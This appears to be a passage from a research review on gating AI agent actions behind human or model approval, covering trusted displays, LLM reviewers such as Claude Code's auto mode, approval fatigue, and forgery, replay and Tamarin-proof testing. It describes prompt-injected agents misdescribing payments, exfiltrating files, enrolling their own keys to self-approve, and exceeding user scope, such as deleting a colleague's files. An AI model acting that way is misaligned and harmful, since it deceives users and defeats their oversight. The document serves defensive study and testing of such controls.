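Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of trusted display on 609 pairs from AgentDojo, each made up of a user task and an injected attack. They simulated the agent rather than running a language model. For each user task, they replayed the benchmark's correct tool calls and inserted the attacker's calls just before the user's last consequential one. The simulated agent then claimed that each of the attacker's calls was the action the user expected.

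A program played the user, comparing the description on the screen with the task and refusing if they differed. When the agent wrote the description, attacks succeeded in 54% of pairs. With the trusted display they succeeded in 3%, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The program never overlooks a difference, so attacks on real users would probably succeed more than 3% of the time.

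A second program treated the agent's explanation as true whenever it was on the screen. Attacks on this approver succeeded in 54% of pairs, with or without the trusted display. When the researchers removed the explanation, the rate fell to 5%. This suggests leaving the explanation off the screen, although users would then have less help with a request they don't recognise.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

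Some products already let a language model approve actions, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 recent models from nine vendors. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that looked slightly suspicious, each presented in three forms: the agent's description, the trusted display with the agent's explanation, and the trusted display alone. With repeated samples, this produced 6,120 decisions.

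The models refused 30% of the attacks when given the agent's description and 98% when given the trusted display. Every model improved, and the lowest refusal rate with the display was 90%. In the email example, all 15 models approved the agent's version and refused the trusted display. With the agent's description, the models were least able to detect attacks that the description left out, such as an extra recipient. With the display, they did worst when the attacker replaced a value with another plausible one, refusing 88% of those attacks.

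The display also led models to refuse 16% of harmless actions, compared with none when they read the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages, and the models objected to it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. The flaw can't explain the improvement on attacks, because the models would still have refused 92% of attacks even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

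The explanation beside the display had little effect on these models, unlike on the program that trusted the agent. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. People may behave like the program or like the models, but the experiments can't show which because they included no human subjects.

### What people notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work with compromised agents in nine realistic scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate from a set of CVs. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, although 75.3% had said they were confident they could recognise AI risks. Some technical experts did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its results. The researchers concluded that a warning should interrupt the user's work and be easy to check. The participants were judging an agent's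 work rather than approving single actions on a trusted display, so the study mainly shows that users can't be expected to detect a compromised agent by themselves.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of the screens to judge six harmful and six harmless requests.

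| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| the arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

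Showing the exact arguments helped far less here than in the simulations. One reason is that two thirds of the harmful requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the individual invoices into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both permitted, and a display of that one action is accurate. To see the problem, the user has to know how the agent made the file.

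The screen in the last row of the table states that connection and repeats the user's original restriction. A separate program supplies the facts by tracking which files the agent read and wrote, so the agent can't alter the account. The screen's advantage over the log is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The screen gave no advantage for violations that depended on several earlier steps. Half of all requests were harmful, far more than a user would normally see, which probably made the volunteers more careful.

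It isn't always clear what counts as an unwanted action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. But 88% of them approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 35% let the agent read private messages, though the researchers classified both as overreach. Some participants may have welcomed the call, so approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, cared about whether an action could be undone as well as whether it matched what they wanted.

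### Does a second device help?

Kodathala and colleagues found that the phone had no measurable benefit over a simpler design, in which trusted code shows the same display on the agent's own machine and the user confirms there without a signature. The two designs gave the same results in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing grants.

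None of these attacks took over the display on the agent's machine. An attacker who did could show the user a false payment or confirm it without asking. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, analyse this stronger attacker mathematically. In their model, a person and a service such as a bank can exchange messages only through a computer that the agent fully controls. They prove that no protocol in this arrangement can guarantee both that the service accepts an honest person's approval and that no attacker can make it accept an approval the person didn't give.

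The user therefore needs something trustworthy outside the agent's control, such as a phone, a hardware wallet, secure hardware attached to the computer, or even a visit to a bank branch. A device must also prove to the service that it generated its own keys, which common tools such as authenticator apps generally can't do. Without that proof, the key may belong to the agent.

Breckenridge and colleagues also consider a user who tries to delegate approval to the agent, from laziness or to avoid blame later. Their stricter definition requires a protocol to prevent this too. Their prototype, Countersign, uses phones or a hardware wallet and requires a button press or a biometric check. A protocol that meets the stricter definition still can't ensure that the user pays attention when pressing the button.

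For a small purchase on a machine the user trusts, a good local display may still be enough.

### Repeated requests and fatigue

An attacker who gets one refusal can ask again. Suppose a user wrongly approves each fraudulent request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one approval in *k* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 0.2, three requests succeed 49% of the time and twenty succeed 99% of the time.

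Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for limits on approval requests in seven runtimes, and none limited the number within a run. In five of them, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals. Agent Step-Up allows one pending approval per session and three per user, merges identical requests, permits six calls a minute and blocks a requester after three refusals. Against the simulated approver that sometimes misses differences, these limits cut the success rate of repeated requests from 100% to between 45% and 60%. The limits give the attacker fewer chances, but each remaining request can still reach the user when they are not paying attention.

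Tighter limits would also block more genuine requests, and an attacker could use up the limit to stop the user from approving anything. After repeated refusals, it may be better to suspend the agent until someone has investigated, since a user who has refused the same kind of payment three times has good reason to suspect the agent.

Frequent requests cause a second problem even when most are genuine. Kodathala and colleagues compared several policies for when to ask for approval, using a model of a ten-task session in which each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one carelessly.

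| The gateway asks about | Attack success per session |
|---|---|
| nothing | 62% |
| everything | 35% |
| amounts and new payees | 31% |

Asking selectively did slightly better than asking about everything. Of the 31%, 25 percentage points came from actions that this policy allowed without asking, and only about six came from mistaken approvals. The policy saved the user's attention for payments but did nothing to stop other attacks. The researchers chose how quickly fatigue builds up, and a different rate can change which policy does best. These figures illustrate a tradeoff but don't show which policy a real gateway should use.

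Some direct evidence shows that people become less careful as they see more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

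Most of these failures occurred even though the prompt showed the user the dangerous command. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. But real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same article. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people seem to read some requests. A plan for a whole task may be easier to judge than a long series of commands.

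In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Should a model approve instead?

Anthropic addresses these problems with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions. The company's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the design.

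The agent can read files, and edit those in the current project, without review. For other actions, such as shell commands, the reviewing model first does a quick check. If that check flags a problem, the model reasons about the action at more length before deciding. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to influence the review, and hidden instructions in a web page don't reach the reviewing model directly. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

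In tests for the March article, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

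By August, Anthropic was arguing that most human review isn't careful. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, who had blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

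An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection at Anthropic's request. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Claude models ran without any approval, so the result reflects the models more than the reviewer. A reviewer's effect is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Codex, attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

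An independent study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found much less favourable results. It tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on routine maintenance tasks. The reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% respectively of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help.

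The main cause was missing information. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, the reviewers wrongly approved between 8% and 26% of these actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. In 384 new runs with the rules stated from the start, no agent proposed a forbidden action.

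These results are compatible with Anthropic's experiment because the two tests involved different kinds of mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, anyone who read the dangerous commands could see that they were dangerous, and a model checks every command equally thoroughly. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that deliberately leaves the user's limits unclear, and a reviewer can't enforce a limit it hasn't been given. The strongest reason to ask a person is that the owner of the files may know a limit without having written it down. Yang and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks. They also took the added rules from the benchmark's answer key, and real users' instructions would probably be less complete.

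A model that reviews actions can't supply the user's signature. If the gateway accepted the model's approval instead, an attacker would only need to mislead the model, and a bank would have no evidence that the user's key had signed the payment. The gateway can instead let the model reject actions and require the user's signature for the rest. An unwanted payment then goes through only if both the model and the user make a mistake.

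Based on Anthropic's figures, the second check may add little when people are tired of prompts. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, those testers saw prompts throughout their sessions. The experiment didn't test whether people read more carefully when a model handles the routine requests and they sign only a few payments a week.

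## How forgery and replay are tested

Developers don't need users to test whether a gateway refuses a forged or reused approval. The result depends only on the gateway and the systems around it, not on whether a user reads the approval request, which varies from one request to the next. Developers submit a fixed set of bad approvals and check that no money moves.

### A test suite for the payment

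Each test starts from the same genuine approval and changes one thing. The user has signed a payment of 200 dollars to the supplier, and the approval is unused and expires in five minutes. The table applies to a gateway built like Agent Step-Up, which stores the action and executes the stored version.

| What the tester submits | Check that should decide | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| the payment without a signature | whether the user has approved this payment | refused |
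| the approval signed with a different private key | the signature, checked against the enrolled public key | refused |
| the genuine signature with one byte changed | the signature | refused |
| the genuine approval with a request to pay 2,000 dollars | the action digest | refused |
| the approval again, after the payment has gone through | the record of used approvals | refused |
| the unused approval, six minutes after signing | the expiry time | refused |
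| the unused approval, from another session | the session named in the signed record | refused |
| the unused approval, twice at the same moment | the atomic change from "approved" to "consumed" | one payment runs |
| the unused approval, unchanged | all of the above | the payment runs |

The last row is a control, because a gateway that had crashed or lost its list of public keys would refuse everything and so get the first seven rows right.

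*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) shows how a test without such a control can mislead. Llama-3.3-70B received a forged instruction to delete files, delivered as the result of a memory lookup, and made no deletion call in 100 trials. This looks like perfect resistance, but the model also made no deletion call in 100 trials where the deletion was properly authorised. When Leong added a user message that read "Yes, proceed" to the authorised version, the model made the call in all 50 trials. The most likely explanation is that the model had been reporting back and waiting for a reply, so its inaction had nothing to do with security.

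The tester should also check the result in the mock bank's records, because a gateway with a bug could report a refusal and pay anyway. Leong tested a gate that controls an agent's file deletions and compared the list of files before and after each trial. In the 600 trials that reached a language model, the gate recorded 151 permitted deletions, and the files had changed in exactly those 151 trials.

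### Direct attacks on two systems

Sambrook and Sovio ran four attacks, 20 times each, on the session layer of their hardware-keystore system. In this system, the agent and the keystore's software perform a handshake with a one-time key before the agent receives its encrypted session token.

| Attack | What stopped it | Successes | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a handshake with a used one-time key. | the record of used keys | 0 of 20 | 2.17 ms |
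| Change one byte of the encrypted token. | the token's authentication tag | 0 of 20 | 0.02 ms |
| Replace the user's request after the session has begun. | a lock on the recorded request | 0 of 20 | 4.10 ms |
| Request more signatures than the token allows. | the signature quota | 0 of 20 | 1.49 ms |

None of the 80 attempts succeeded. No language model took part, and the researchers switched off the model that normally judges requests, so the attempts tested only the checks themselves. The same study's prompt-injection trials, by contrast, depended partly on whether an agent followed a hidden instruction.

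The altered token failed about a hundred times faster than the other attacks, which helps confirm that the program found the mismatch without contacting the keystore's server. Users don't sign individual actions in this system, so the second attack shows that the agent can't alter a session token, but it doesn't test whether the agent can forge a user's approval.

A similar caution applies to aiAuthZ. Kodathala made 25 QR-code receipts with the wrong key, and the verifier accepted none. aiAuthZ issues such receipts after it has accepted a message, and it uses message tags, not receipts, to authorise tool calls. The software's 58 automated tests, which all pass, separately cover the checks on message tags and nonces.

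The control for the receipts was also imperfect, because two of the 25 genuine receipts failed to verify even though nobody had altered the images. Some of the forged receipts may therefore have failed because the software couldn't read the QR code, not because the key was wrong.

### What zero successes show

No successes in 20 attempts doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. When none of *n* attempts succeeds, the upper end of the interval is

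3.84 / (*n* + 3.84).

If an attack fails in all 20 attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is about 16%. The limit falls to about 13% after 25 failed attempts with no successes and 4.6% after 80, and it takes 381 to bring it below 1%. An attack that succeeds 16% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row in about 3% of experiments.

The keystore's 4.6% figure is also too reassuring, because it combines four different attacks. Only 20 of the 80 attempts would have exposed a flaw in the quota check, so the limit for each attack is 16%.

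The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a deterministic check gives the same result each time the tester submits the same altered token to the same software in the same state. After the first attempt, the other 19 add almost nothing. The 16% figure is therefore far too pessimistic for that input, and the 20 attempts may provide no information about a different one.

Leong tested five kinds of forged or replayed record, submitting each kind 50 times for each of three language models, and the system rejected all 750. It rejected each record before calling any model, so testing with three models rather than one made no difference to the check.

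A large number of trials can mislead in the same way when a model takes part. In another of Leong's experiments, a filter replaced forged instructions with a notice, and none of 10,245 model responses carried out the attack. If those responses were independent, the upper limit on the attack's success rate would be about 0.03%. But they came from only 74 combinations of model and scenario, and counting each combination once gives a limit of 4%.

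Repeating a test is useful when something varies between attempts. Two submissions sent at the same time may arrive in a different order on each attempt, and a flaw may appear only when they arrive a few microseconds apart. A tester should repeat this test thousands of times, with different delays and under heavy load.

For the other rows, varying the attack is better than repeating it. Leong resubmitted 452 tokens immediately after their first use, and the system rejected all of them. This is strong evidence that the system blocks immediate reuse within one running program. A single attempt after restarting the gateway, after restoring a backup, or against a second copy of the gateway would reveal more than another immediate reuse.

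Varied tests also found a flaw that repeating the same test would have missed. Leong's system was supposed to reject records more than 300 seconds old, and it did reject those that were 400 seconds old. But it accepted a record dated 600 seconds in the future, because it calculated the record's age as minus 600 seconds, which is less than 300. It now rejects any record dated more than five seconds ahead. The test record had a valid tag made with the system's own key, so to exploit the flaw an attacker would have needed that key or a legitimate signer who issued records with future dates.

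One of 473 attacks exposed the flaw, but only 33 of the attacks tested the gate's checks directly. The other 440 were certain to count as failures because the system had issued no permission that could have allowed them. The useful result is therefore one success in 33 varied tests.

A tester can vary the payment suite in similar ways, such as by changing each field in turn, submitting an approval just before and just after it expires, or sending two fields called "amount". The tester can also submit an altered but still valid copy of a used ECDSA signature, which the system has to reject using its record of used approvals.

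### Rejection for the wrong reason

A gateway can reject a bad approval without running the check that the tester meant to examine. In the first version of Leong's evaluation, the system rejected all 300 replayed records. According to the log, it rejected them because of an invalid message authentication code. None had reached the freshness check or the record of used nonces, so the system would have rejected all 300 even if both had been missing.

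An expiry test can easily end up testing the signature instead. If a tester changes a fresh approval's expiry time to yesterday, the signature becomes invalid, and the gateway refuses the approval before checking the expiry time. To test expiry, the tester has to use a test key to sign an approval with a past expiry time, or move the gateway's clock forward.

aiAuthZ checks a message's age first, then its tag, then its nonce. To test the nonce record, a tester has to resend a message within 300 seconds. After that, the age check rejects the message before its nonce is checked.

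The simplest remedy is to log which check rejected each attempt and compare it with the check that should have rejected it. aiAuthZ returns a separate reason for each failure, and Agent Step-Up reports "effect_mismatch" when the arguments have changed. In Leong's repaired evaluation, all 750 rejections came from the intended checks. The system rejected records with the wrong key or altered content because their authentication code was invalid, old records because they had expired, replayed records because their nonce had already been used, and plain text because it had no signed envelope.

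Logging must not change the gateway's behaviour. CATP is a system that checks coding agents' tool calls and keeps signed records of its decisions. In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) describes a logging program that captured the system's answer and passed it on only after the check had finished. The coding agent Codex missed the late answer, so its handling of refusals stopped working.

A tester can also remove one check at a time, because overlapping checks improve security but can hide a broken one. In a test copy of the gateway, they switch off the record of used approvals and run the suite again. Reusing an approval and submitting one twice at once should now both succeed, and every other result should stay the same. If the gateway still refuses the reused approval, another check is blocking it, and the original test did not show whether the record works.

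Running two versions of a check side by side gives similar information without switching anything off. Leong ran an older file-path check alongside a stricter one and enforced only the stricter one's decisions. In 34 requests, a symbolic link inside the permitted folder led to files outside it. The older check would have allowed all 34, but the stricter one refused them.

The expected answers also have to come from somewhere other than the gateway. One of Leong's original tests used the gateway's own rule to determine whether an attack had succeeded, so it couldn't have reported a successful attack whatever the gateway did. After Leong corrected the test, the gateway still rejected all 12 attacks.

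*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) shows how few attacks may reach a particular check. The researchers sent 94 attack commands to an agent in a restricted environment and sorted them by outcome:

- The tools or the command shell refused 57.
- The approval check refused 4.
- The agent itself refused 5.
- 10 couldn't run in that installation.
- 11 ran but had no effect.
- 2 were inconclusive.
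- 5 took effect.

Five of the 94 commands took effect. The researchers calculated the attack success rate from only the 66 commands that had tested the restrictions, which gives 7.6%. Counting every harmless outcome as a successful defence would give 5.3%. Only four of the 94 commands produced evidence about approvals. One of the five that took effect deleted a decoy file outside the agent's workspace without any error message, so a tester who read only the messages would have missed it.

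### Valid signatures on contradictory records

Wrong-key tests can't find errors that appear only after a signature has passed verification. Zhou designed tests for these errors. CATP logs each decision and can later issue a signed receipt for it, which an auditor's software checks against a copy of the log.

Zhou prepared 13 cases, all signed with a valid test key, and recorded the expected result of each before running it. In one, an action was marked as refused in the log but as allowed in the receipt. There was also a genuine receipt, which the software had to accept. Zhou checked the exact error messages to tell a real rejection from an unrelated crash.

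The software got eight of the 13 cases right but wrongly accepted the other five, in which the receipt's decision, tool, reason, rule or time contradicted the log. It had verified the signature but hadn't compared those fields with the log. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the software got all 13 right on the same files. A faulty or dishonest signer could have produced these receipts, but an outsider without the key couldn't.

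A broader set of 29 cases covered altered records, the wrong public key, a receipt reused for another action, and 20 simultaneous requests. In one case, Zhou deleted the newest entries from the log and correctly predicted that the software would not detect the deletion. Including a known weakness in a test suite is useful because the result will change if a later version fixes it.

Another test found that the software connecting CATP to Codex lost information before hashing, because it joined a command's arguments with spaces. A command to print "a b" and a command to print "a" and then "b" therefore became the same action with the same hash, although the second prints "ab". No test of the signature can detect this, because the two commands are already identical when the system computes the hash. Zhou used artificial inputs and didn't establish that Codex ever sends commands in this form.

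### Symbolic proofs in Tamarin

A test suite covers only the attacks someone thought of. Tamarin instead analyzes every possible sequence of messages in a simplified model of a protocol, for any number of sessions. In the model, a signature is an abstract object, not a string of bytes.

The attacker in the model controls the network and can read, block, replay and recombine every message. The model assumes perfect cryptography, so nobody can sign without the key or find two inputs with the same hash. In the model of Agent Step-Up by Kodathala and colleagues, the attacker also controls the agent.

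The researchers describe what the gateway, the phone and the attacker can do. They then state a property, called a lemma, for Tamarin to check, such as "each approval leads to at most one execution."

Kodathala and colleagues checked 53 lemmas across seven models, and all had the expected result. Some of the models were deliberately weakened, and the expected result was an attack, so the 53 results are not all proofs that the system is secure. Other lemmas check that a genuine approval can lead to a payment. They serve as a control, because every security property would be trivially true in a model where no payment could run.

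The proofs rest on three hypotheses. The researchers removed each in turn and left everything else unchanged.

| Hypothesis | Attack without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides from the trusted display, not the agent's explanation. | The agent describes a payment of 500 as a payment of 5. | The user's device signed the real payment. |
| Only the device's owner can enrol a user's first passkey. | The agent enrols its own key and approves its own calls. | Each approval still runs at most once. |
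| The approval page shows the action that it asks the passkey to sign. | The page shows one payment and obtains a signature on another. | The user's device signed the payment that runs. |

Removing the hypothesis about enrolment made four of the main lemmas fail, including the lemma that an outsider could rely on the signature. Removing either of the other two hypotheses made two lemmas fail. The proof that an approval runs at most once uses none of the three hypotheses.

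The researchers then checked the same lemmas on weaker designs. A dash means that they didn't state the lemma for that design.

| Design | The user approved the action that ran | The user's device signed it | One approval, one run | The agent can't approve its own calls | An outsider can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Step-Up | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| approval not tied to an action | fails | fails | holds | holds | – |
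| description written by the agent | fails | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| approvals never used up | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| one-time code | fails | – | holds | fails | – |
| "yes" in the chat | fails | – | holds | fails | – |
| shared-key MAC | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

Two of these designs, the one that never uses up approvals and the one with a shared-key MAC, are Agent Step-Up with one part changed. Each loses exactly one property, which shows which part provides that property. Switching off one check in a test copy of the gateway is the same method.

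The second row shows why the model shouldn't be treated as a description of the software. In the model, an approval that isn't tied to an action still runs only once, but in the scripted attacks on the software version of that design, reusing an approval succeeded every time. The model and the software must therefore handle or count reuse differently, and the proof applies only to the model.

### What a symbolic proof leaves out

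Proving a protocol secure doesn't rule out mistakes in the code that implements it. The Tamarin model assumes that two different actions always have different encodings. If a program joins command arguments in the way Zhou found, that assumption is false and the proof doesn't apply to the program. Kodathala and colleagues also left nonces and expiry times out of the model. They treat each approval's unique identifier as a substitute for both, so the proof doesn't cover mistakes in the code that checks whether an approval has expired.

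A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as how long a check takes. Suppose a gateway compares a MAC tag byte by byte and stops at the first wrong byte. A guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the difference could work out the tag one byte at a time, without learning the key. aiAuthZ avoids this with a comparison that takes the same time wherever the first wrong byte is. Tamarin's model doesn't include timing, so it can't distinguish the safe comparison from the unsafe one.

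The proof also assumes that the user decides from the trusted display, and doesn't show that people read it.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| direct tests | This version of the software refuses these inputs. | It refuses inputs nobody has tried. |
| a game-based proof | The attacker's chance of success is below a stated limit if the premises hold. | The premises hold and the software follows the protocol. |
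| a symbolic proof | No sequence of messages breaks the rules of the model. | The algorithms are strong and the software matches the model. |
| an agent benchmark | These agents fail or succeed this often on these tasks. | The rates apply to other attacks, models or settings. |

SUDP's theorem has a game-based proof, so it accounts for the chance that an attacker breaks the signature scheme, which Tamarin assumes to be zero. But Tamarin can automatically search through combinations of sessions and messages that a person might overlook in a proof by hand.

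A proof's premises are also a good source of tests. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper about robots controlled by language models, defines replay as a game in which the attacker keeps the signed permission for a finished mission and wins if the system accepts the same mission again. The definition assumes that nobody restores the record of finished missions to an earlier state. On a payment gateway, a tester can test that premise by making the 200-dollar payment, restoring a backup made before the payment, and submitting the approval again.

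Agent benchmarks don't measure resistance to forgery, because their results depend on how the model behaves. Kodathala's AgentDojo attacks failed even without a gateway, so adding one couldn't lower the attack success rate. A low rate may therefore reflect a cautious model, a weak attack or a good gateway. The AgentDojo results for Agent Step-Up's display also depend on the simulated approver.

*TRAP* (2026) describes ReplayBench, a benchmark that separates these explanations better. It replays genuine tool results, such as an account balance that a bank returned yesterday, not approvals. It measures whether the old result reached the agent, whether the agent then requested a wrong action, whether the system's checks accepted that action, and whether the final state was wrong. If the agent never requests a wrong action, the trial provides no evidence about the checks. ReplayBench also runs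 every task without an attack, and with a defence switched on, to find out whether the defence blocks legitimate work.

The definition of success can change a benchmark's result more than the choice of defence does. In 14,294 trials, Leong measured how often models from 29 services issued a forbidden deletion. The average was 1.21% when only calls that named the protected folder counted, 12.9% when calls on a folder containing it counted too, and 20.2% when any deletion call counted. Leong chose the first rule before collecting the data and the second afterwards. A direct test of a payment gateway avoids most of this ambiguity because it checks whether the mock bank receives an order that the user didn't sign.

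Test results also go out of date faster than proofs. A proof remains valid as long as the protocol and its premises stay the same, but any software update can break a check. Kodathala and colleagues ran their matrix of attacks on an earlier version of Agent Step-Up than they used in their main experiments. Because the payment suite needs no language model or human approver, developers can run it automatically on every new version before release.
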